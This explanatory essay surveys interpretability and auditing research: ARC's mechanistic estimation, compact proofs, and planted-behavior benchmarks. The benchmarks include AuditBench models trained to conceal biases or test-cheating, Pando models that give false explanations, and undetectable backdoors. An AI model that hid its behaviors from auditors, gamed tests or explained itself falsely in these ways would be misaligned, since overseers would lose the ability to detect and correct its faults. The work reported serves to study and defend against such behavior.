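We could draw 10,000 random pairs of inputs and average the outputs. Single outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.83, so this average typically misses by about 0.83/√10,000 ≈ 0.008. We could also calculate. The difference between two independent standard normal values is normal with variance 2. When a normal value has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its positive part averages σ/√(2π). Here σ is √2, so

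average = √2 / √(2π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.564

This answer is exact and takes a few operations. Sampling would need about 68 million pairs to reduce the typical error to 0.0001, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.

Most networks have no exact formula, so ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) compares methods by their mean squared error for a given amount of computing.

ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, offers a rule against assuming that unseen behavior resembles behavior we have seen. The rule still allows running examples. Suppose we ask whether whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. We score each even case +1 and each odd case −1, check 1,000 numbers, and find 520 even and 480 odd. Sampling gives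 an estimated average score of 40/1,000 = 0.04, assuming the unchecked numbers are like these. A mechanistic estimate could start from the default that even and odd cases balance among the unchecked numbers, so that only the checked numbers contribute and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

If the default is wrong, the estimate is wrong too. ARC claims that any such failure would have a reason, which someone could point out and add to the calculation.

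### From one neuron to a whole network

The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a bell curve. Call the first neuron's output *h*₁, and add a second neuron with output *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). A neuron in the next layer outputs max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1). Its estimated average depends on what the calculation assumes:

| Assumption about *h*₁ and *h*₂ | Estimated average |
|---|---|
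| They are independent, and their sum is normal | 0.533 |
| They have their true covariance, and their sum is normal | 0.408 |
| None (exact calculation) | 0.399 |

The first estimate is far off because *h*₁ and *h*₂ are never active together, so their sum varies less than it would if they were independent. Including this fact in the calculation removes most of the error. The rest comes from assuming the sum follows a bell curve.

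Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended this method to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They represent the activations in each layer by their cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution's shape. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the input's cumulants and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but usually reduces the error.

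Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of computing, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling. They also proved that at any fixed depth, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width if the target error is small enough. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes the max(0, …) function used in their experiments, but they expect the result to extend beyond polynomials.

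To measure the errors, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs and treated the average as the truth. An agent could do the same with access level 2.

The method is most useful for rare events. In one experiment, the researchers estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeds 3. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples require, they kept the relative error below 30% even for events with a probability of 1 in 570,000. A sample of 5,695 inputs has only a 1% chance of containing such an event, so sampling would nearly always estimate its probability as zero. ARC wants to use such estimates to learn whether a highly capable AI system would ever undermine human control, since such a system might recognize a test and behave well during it.

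These results are evidence for a conjecture that ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) named the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, some mechanistic method can estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well and with the same amount of computing. The intuition is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. The conjecture implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. For trained networks, Wu and colleagues add that the method must also receive the training history, or whatever other process selected the weights.

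### Counting what remains surprising

An accurate estimate need not explain much. Running a network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy and no insight into how it works. ARC therefore has a second, stricter test called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on the side you named in advance. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) applies the test to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could equally have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

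A simple explanation starts with the final gate, which is an OR. On random inputs, an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Noticing that the gate is an OR and not an AND costs 1 bit, and the outputs remain somewhat surprising:

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107 bits

A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, so the final gate computes "*A* or not *A*", which is always true. Confirming this takes 23 yes-or-no checks of the gates and leaves nothing unexplained, so the total is 23 bits.

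ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. For the circuit, ARC knew how many random choices had gone into the design. For a trained network, the size of the weights gives only an upper limit on the bits of optimization, so deciding whether the network is fully understood takes some judgement.

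### Ten weights, 32 weights, 432 weights

In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Its researchers had spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second-largest. Their results for three of these were:

| Weights | Length of list | Network's accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
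| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The 10-weight network compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second, and ARC worked out from the weights that the multiples take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, their relative sizes guarantee the right answer. In the other two they would have to be exactly equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes when the two numbers are very close together, at a rate of

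1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate, and finding it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs. The checks used 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the first four regions and 22 for the near-equality in the other two, 40 in total. ARC also used the analysis to write a version that is always right. Its two neurons compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), the same pair as in the earlier example.

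Checking every region this way becomes impractical for longer lists because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

In the 432-weight network, ARC found formulas for five of the 16 neurons. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and others track the largest number with one item left out. Using this idea, the researchers built a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the trained network's other 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected, and small errors in the formulas add up. ARC could not calculate the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling estimates it, and says doing so would be "a major research breakthrough". A volunteer later closely fitted the activations of four neurons, using the two largest numbers so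 far and the time since the largest appeared, but called this far from a complete explanation.

Approximate formulas for five of the 16 neurons were not enough to predict what the network does, though they would be an excellent start if the goal were to label neurons. This supports Hilton's complaint about counting readable neurons.

### What ARC has done since

ARC has since worked mainly on random networks, and hopes to adapt its methods to each step of training later. It has developed fairly general methods for problems that involve averages of random products. In 2026 it launched a public contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks, which had 32 hidden layers in the first full phase.

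ARC's own method worked less well at that depth. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that tracking cumulants up to third order gave a 46-fold gain with four layers but only a 1.3-fold gain with 32. The best published entries used sampling, which they often improved by analyzing the network. For example, one team used a quick calculation to find the neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, and used its samples on the others. The leading entries had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than the best published ones, but their creators published nothing, so the contest has not shown which kind of method works best at that depth.

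The next phase, which closed on October 17, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). These should suit ARC's method better, because Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error shrinks with a power of depth divided by width, and this ratio fell from 1/8 in the previous phase to 1/64.

Paul Christiano, one of the senior researchers on that paper, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the work as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior, which he considers less likely than not. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about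 10%.

The approach still lacks a way to account for what training adds to a random network. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Proofs rule out errors like the one in the mechanistic estimate of 0.533 above, and they can also measure how good an explanation is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

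The simplest proof runs the network on every list. A shorter one uses some knowledge of how the network works. It has a single attention head, which attends most to the largest number and copies it. Because of the way attention combines its inputs, the network gets a list right whenever it gets certain simpler lists right. These keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value. For 5, 9, 20, 7, they include 5, 5, 20, 7 and 9, 9, 20, 7. The number of lists to check therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs avoid this cubic growth by also using the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

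| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check only the simpler lists ("cubic") | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also use the attention pattern ("sub-cubic") | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Reducing the computation further lowers accuracy much more.

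This arrangement suits AI agents because a mistaken explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. The proof assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes its worst possible value, so a bad explanation only lowers the bound. An agent could not raise its score with a vague or fluent description, and no scorer has to interpret the wording. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, regardless of how it was found, and cites two later studies that use the approach.

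The grade also depends on the algebra in the proof, though, so a low bound may not mean that the explanation is poor. The last two proofs in the table differ by a trick for adding two quantities when one of them barely varies. They use about the same amount of understanding by Gross and colleagues' own measure, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds still tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation. The researchers say that the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the networks.

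The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was small errors that have no pattern. Suppose an explanation describes each of 10,000 parts with a typical error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. But a proof that cannot rule out that all the errors have the same sign must allow for a sum of at least 1,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

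For this reason, ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. It instead assumes that errors are unrelated until someone finds a pattern in them. On the same task, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds did. However, an overlooked pattern can make an estimate wrong without any warning.

### Where calculation reaches its limits

All of these results concern small or random networks. The transformers Gross and colleagues studied have one layer and about 8,300 weights. The largest trained network that ARC claimed to understand at AlgZoo's release has 32 weights. ARC's methods may also produce calculations that people cannot follow. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but doubts that "interpretability" is the right word.

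The calculations also need someone to specify precisely the inputs and the quantity to estimate. A bell curve or a complete set of lists is easy to specify, but the messages people send to a chatbot are not. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help, so ARC would learn a description of the inputs from data and apply its rule against sampling only to the network. This would require access level 3.

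Cryptography sets a more fundamental limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off. Most cryptographers also believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that standard mechanistic analysis would be "hopeless in the worst case" if someone scrambled a network's weights in this way.

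Neither argument shows that ordinary training produces anything this well hidden. But ARC wants methods that would work even if it did, and plans to watch training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights. Its matching-sampling conjecture for trained networks also assumes access to the training history. So even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply that an agent with only the finished weights could match sampling.

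## Networks with a planted answer

ARC's approach works only for quantities that can be defined exactly. For less precise questions, researchers often plant the ground truth themselves. They build a mechanism or behavior into a network, hide it from the investigator and score what the investigator finds. HYVE's compiled circuits and the MIT team's flattering Gemma were both used in tests of this kind.

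The answer key comes from people (access level 4), so such a test does not satisfy P3 by itself. But a tool that reliably finds planted answers might also be trustworthy on networks without a key.

### Programs turned into weights

The cleanest way to plant an answer is to write a short program and compile it into the network's weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that does this for transformers. It turns operations on single tokens into MLP blocks and operations that move information between tokens into attention heads. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

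One of their programs sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, it counts how many of the others are smaller, so the list 30, 10, 20 gives the counts 2, 0, 1. These counts are the numbers' places in the sorted list, starting from 0. In the compiled network, the first attention layer and MLP block compute the counts, and the second attention layer moves each number to its place.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed sorting network was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (cosine similarity of about 0.8). It seems to have stored position in the list as a single quantity, instead of using a separate slot for each possible position as the original did. The program therefore no longer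 described exactly how the network worked. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to follow a known program. They assigned each of the program's variables to a part of the network. They then made matching swaps in the program and the network, as in tests of causal abstraction, and trained the network to give the program's output.

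This leaves a loophole. Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2 and one part of the network is supposed to do the whole computation. Two spare parts could add *x* and −*x*, which cancel out whenever researchers swap only the assigned part, but changing just one spare part would change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the spare parts during training and penalized any effect on the output.

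Their collection has 86 small transformers, and they tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits people had found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while plain edge attribution patching did badly.

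But the networks' gradients were unusually small, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small gradients could explain why subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching, which both rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC. If so, part of ACDC's lead comes from the way the circuits were planted.

### Functions in a closed box

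*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) also tests investigators, but without any network internals. It has more than 2,000 functions that an investigator can only run on inputs of its choice. Some are formulas, some rearrange letters, and some imitate neurons by scoring how closely a word relates to a hidden topic. Some have a local exception, such as a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined".

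The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. GPT-4 is long out of date, but its mistakes show what such tests can reveal. It tended to start by testing common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders. When it received a few relevant examples first, its success on hidden topics rose from 56% to 89%. It scored the same with the examples alone, so the experiments added nothing on this task. On factual relations, the experiments raised its success from 74% to 92%.

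GPT-4 also misread its own data. In one run, it measured a function that fell from 8.05 at an input of 5 to 0.76 at an input of 8, then reported that the fall was between −6 and 0. It often missed small exceptions, which matters for audits because a harmful behavior may appear on very few inputs.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show a chosen behavior. The name comes from biology, where it refers to animals such as the flies and mice used in research. The *AuditBench* models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that cover 14 different behaviors. One model favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

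The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained the models to conceal it. The milder method trains only on replies that reveal nothing. The stronger one, KTO, also uses admissions as examples of what to avoid. With 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training concealment, there are 56 models.

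The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion: the model continues raw text, with many openings written by a second model | 58.0% |
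| User sampling: the model writes the user's messages, in many situations written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model continues replies whose first words a second model wrote | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor, using its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: a direction meant to make replies more honest, added to the activations | 22.3% |

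The improvement came from the second model, which supplied far more varied prompts than the investigator wrote by itself. User sampling worked especially well on the model that is always positive toward Anthropic staff. When asked to write a user's message, that model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on this clue. The investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with milder concealment, while none of the white-box tools helped.

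How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the models had been trained. The researchers tested five: two kinds of steering, SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the document-trained models with milder concealment, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment they made almost no difference, and on all the KTO models they lowered success by almost four percentage points.

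The black-box tools had similar trouble. Text completion with a second model succeeded in 87% of runs on the document-trained models with milder concealment, but on the conversation-trained KTO models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

### Evidence that the agent does not use

A tool can reveal the right information without helping the investigator. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

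Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs the tool distracted the agent, as when honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have and the agent pursued those. The agent could also see relevant evidence without thinking of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

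The gap is not universal. One model expressed skepticism whenever people discussed specific AI regulations. On the easiest version, the investigator found this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone. SAE features about AI governance raised that to eight. Prefilling with a second model still did better, finding it in 15 runs.

These rates therefore measure the tool and the agent together, so a low score for SAE features does not show that the features lacked the answer. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and *AuditBench* suggests that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

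### When a model explains itself

Prompting can do well because some models reveal their behavior in conversation. To measure what internal tools add, researchers have to control how much a model reveals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues did this with 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, each trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Every input has ten fields, and the rule uses one to four of them.

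For example, one rule might be that a request breaks a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their true rule and a third to give no explanation. The rest learned to answer by the true rule but explain their answers with a false one that uses entirely different fields.

The investigator saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this, and another model applied the rule to 90 further inputs. The table shows the percentage of those answers it predicted correctly:

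| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Simply asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanation was truthful. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient-based methods added about three to five points, and the other internal tools added almost nothing.

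Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the input already give. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

If the model's output already explains its rule in full, *I* is 0 and no tool can help. If *I* is 0.02 (on this scale a fair coin flip carries 0.69), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. A benchmark that ignores the model's answers to direct questions can therefore credit an internal tool with information that asking the model would have produced.

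A program that used neither the network's internals nor a language model scored close to the gradient methods. It took a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples, and scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones. It had an advantage because its design assumed, correctly, that the rule was a decision tree. Even so, a better reasoner might have got part of the gradients' benefit from the examples alone.

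### Why gradients helped

Zhong and colleagues calculated a gradient score for each field by measuring how steeply the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits changes with each of the field's tokens, then adding up the results. Relevance patching, a related method, also scores each field's contribution to the answer.

They then asked what made one field's score differ from another's in 80 of the models, which decide whether to buy a car:

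| Share of the variation explained by | Relevance patching | Gradients | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which field it is | 3% | 5% | 47% |
| The field's value | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Whether the rule uses the field | 56% | 19% | 2% |

The logit lens mostly showed what the input was about. Every description mentions the car's color, for example, so color can show up in the activations whether or not the rule uses it. The gradient methods measured whether a field affected the decision. This explains why relevance patching helped more with naming the right fields than with predicting answers, since an investigator who knows the rule uses price still has to find the price at which the answer changes. On a 100-point score for naming the right fields, relevance patching beat the ten examples alone by 16.8 points.

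To see how much better an investigator could get, the researchers gave the problem to Claude Code, a coding agent. It tried 78 designs in about 25.5 hours for around $600, with no human advice about methods. It could improve its designs by trial and error because the planted rules let it score each one.

The agent's best design scored 82.7% on the car models, against 80.7% for relevance patching. On the two other kinds of decision, which the agent had not practiced on, the design scored 80.6% against 79.2%. Most of these gains are within the margin of error. The agent discarded more than 45 ideas, including several based on SAE features and attention weights, and found no new source of information about the rule. One agent's search cannot rule out such a source, but it makes it less likely that better prompts or formatting would fix the weaker tools.

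### How the planting shapes the result

The same answer can be easy or hard to find depending on how researchers planted it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions. The biases were diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. The training covered only the choice of answer, not the reasoning.

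The researchers later asked the models to reason step by step and measured how often the reasoning behind a biased answer openly used the bias. Across 163 models, this rate correlated at 0.79 with how well an auditing agent found the bias through prompting alone. Part of the correlation may come from differences between the biases, since the agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. It still shows how much finding a bias through prompting can depend on whether the model states it, which none of the training directly controlled.

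Wang, Bau and Wallace also retrained 80 of the *Pando* models that gave no explanations, using DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The earlier training to output a single word had damaged these models. Their score for general conversation was 86% of the original Gemma's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from Gemma's. Retraining repaired much of this damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its poor results in *Pando* may partly reflect the damage. The researchers stress that this evidence is only correlational.

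A model that shows its behavior more often is easier to catch, which could explain some of these differences. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They largely removed frequency as a factor by adjusting the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often.

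The versions still differed widely in how easily four white-box tools could reveal the quirk. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, base model and tool. In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the quirk into data that the model's developers had used late in its original training. Quirks trained in this way were usually among the hardest to find.

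Copying a quirk through ordinary replies made it even harder to detect. The researchers trained a fresh model of a different design on a planted model's replies. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these copies, compared with 41.1% in models where it was planted directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace inside the model that the copies do not inherit.

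*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* had already found such marks. In that study, an agent that could see the change in activations was more than 30 times better at identifying details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only prompt the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Szablewski and colleagues mixed quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data and found no such pattern. In eight comparisons, activation oracles did substantially worse twice, substantially better twice and about the same four times.

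### From planted behavior to natural behavior

People want to audit models whose faults nobody planted. The inference from planted to natural cases runs roughly as follows:

1. The answer key correctly describes what the network does.
2. Planted behavior leaves the same kind of evidence inside a network as natural behavior.
3. Finding a natural behavior requires no harder a search.
4. So a tool's success rate on planted cases predicts its success on natural ones.

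The answer key is usually right about the planted behavior, but it can leave out others. In the first version of *AuditBench*, an error in the KTO data caused many models to end their replies with an invented user message. This appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts the researchers scanned. They corrected the data and retrained the affected models. Before the correction, an agent that reported only this behavior would have failed the test even though its report was accurate.

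The weakest assumption is that planted and natural behaviors leave similar evidence inside the network. Even the same quirk leaves more readable evidence when planted one way than another, so there is little reason to expect natural training to match either. The results for realistic training and for copied quirks suggest that natural behaviors may be harder to find, though the models had only about a billion weights and the quirks were harmless.

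The search is also easier in planted tests than in real audits, as it was with the flattering Gemma. The *AuditBench* investigator was told that there was a behavior to find and was not penalized for wrong guesses. In a real audit, a false alarm could delay the release of a harmless model. So a 58% success rate in such a test is poor evidence that an audit would find 58% of natural faults.

Several of these groups draw a more modest conclusion from failures. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which cannot find the circuits in their small networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Zhong and colleagues say much the same about the tools that failed on their simple rules. This argument holds only if the planted case is easier for the tool being tested, which is not always true. The InterpBench networks had unusually small gradients, and damage from training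 may have impaired the logit lens. The SAEs in *Pando* were trained before the hidden rules existed, so they may have lacked features for those rules.

Planted tests may still rank tools correctly when their success rates don't transfer, but only if planting affects all the tools about equally. If it raised every tool's success rate by 20 points, for example, the ranking would stay the same. *AuditBench* provides evidence that the effect is uneven. White-box tools beat ordinary chat on one group of models and lost to it on others, even though the behaviors and the agent were the same. Testing only the first group would have led to recommending the wrong tools for the rest.

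Some comparisons gave more consistent results. Honesty steering did harm across all the *AuditBench* groups. In *Pando*, gradient methods beat the ten examples alone for all three kinds of decision, whether the explanations were true, false or absent. The *Pando* result is good evidence about simple rules in fine-tuned versions of one small model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, with the behavior appearing equally often in each.

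An agent that had only the subject network could follow part of this advice by planting answers itself. It could train copies of the network to show behaviors it chose, leaving the original weights frozen, and measure which tools reveal those behaviors. But it could plant only behaviors it had thought of, and tests on the copies would not show whether the original network's own faults leave similar evidence.

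## What the weights cannot settle

Researchers who plant a behavior in a network know what an investigator should find. For an ordinary network, part of the answer may lie outside the weights, however good the investigator's tools are. Three arguments for this concern the inputs a network will receive, the words people use to describe it, and their reasons for wanting to understand it.

### Which inputs will arrive

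A model's weights don't show how often a flaw will cause errors in use. Suppose two hospitals run identical copies of a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose whenever a message contains a certain old abbreviation. The first hospital banned the abbreviation, and nobody there uses it. Staff at the second type it 20 times a day, so the chatbot recommends about 7,300 wrong doses a year. An investigator with only the weights would have to write the same report for both hospitals.

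The argument from inputs generalizes this case:

1. The weights and architecture determine what a network would do on any input.
2. The harm it does in use also depends on which inputs it receives.
3. The weights and architecture do not determine which inputs it will receive.
4. So the file alone cannot show how much harm the network will do.

If *h*(*x*) is the harm done by the network's answer to input *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the share of messages that are *x*, then

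average harm per message = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

The file determines the answer to *x*, but *p*(*x*) depends on the hospital.

Even the answer to a question about a network's own connections can depend on inputs. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer that researchers rewrote as direct connections between tokens, features and predictions. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next token is to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection only makes predictions worse. When the researchers removed the 70% of connections that had the least effect on that text, the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to the correct next token fell by only about 1%.

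*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), raises a similar concern about Goodfire's recent work on neurons. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The writer asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether the findings hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. The post reports no experiments, but a small average increase in error could hide a large increase on rare texts.

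An auditor could try to avoid the problem by covering every possible input, because what the staff type doesn't matter if the chatbot never recommends a wrong dose. Gross and colleagues covered all 16.8 million possible inputs of their small transformers. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens, and a computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years. Calculation could in principle replace testing each text, but mechanistic estimates and proofs do not yet work on trained networks of useful size. Even a complete audit would avoid the problem only if it found no harmful answers. If it found one, the auditor would need to know how likely that input was, which depends on *p*(*x*).

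A language model's weights do contain information about which texts are likely, because the model was trained largely to predict text. But the two hospitals' copies make identical predictions, which cannot be right about both hospitals.

The argument therefore succeeds for questions about harm in use, but it does not apply to conditional questions, such as whether the abbreviation changes the recommended dose. An agent at access level 2 could find that it does and warn both hospitals, which could then check their own records.

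### What a label means

An agent might find a feature that is active both when a language model bluffs at poker and when it falsely tells a customer that a flight is full, and label the feature "deception". Two people could agree about every activation and still disagree about the label, because one of them doesn't count bluffing within the rules as deception.

The argument from words starts from the premise that a label is right only if it fits how people use the word. The weights determine when a feature labelled "deception" is active, but not how people use that word, so the weights alone cannot show that the label is right. More experiments on the feature would not settle whether a bluff is deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers as continuing partners, partly to clarify its concepts.

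The best objection is that the explainer has already learned from human writing how people use the word. That is often enough in practice, so an agent need not ask people about every label. But this knowledge came from outside the subject network, and the agent cannot check it against that network.

The subject network's concepts may also fit human words badly. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, take it as a premise that machines form different concepts of the world than people do. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They expect such differences to grow as machines surpass people. They suspect that the Go program AlphaGo's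 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, which surprised top players, reflected a general concept people still do not understand.

An agent might therefore do better without human words. If a system invented 10,000 terms for a network, defined each exactly in terms of activations, and used them to predict every output perfectly, would it have explained the network?

Predicting a network's outputs perfectly is not enough to explain it. Running the network also does this, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers do not count that as understanding. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, a good explanation uses regularities to compress what people have observed, and in doing so answers a "why" question and helps a listener understand. Its companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), also considers compression and the ability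 to communicate understanding that generalizes.

The imaginary system could do very well on compression. If its account is much shorter than the weights and still works on new inputs, the system has found real regularities that a second copy could use. But it has not yet explained anything to people, because they don't know what its terms mean.

People might be able to learn a model's unfamiliar concepts. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. They propose coining words for such concepts. In a first experiment, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary without changing its existing weights, including one for the model's own notion of a good answer. They argue that a useful word has to be general enough to reuse, specific enough to be informative, and possible for the learner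 to grasp.

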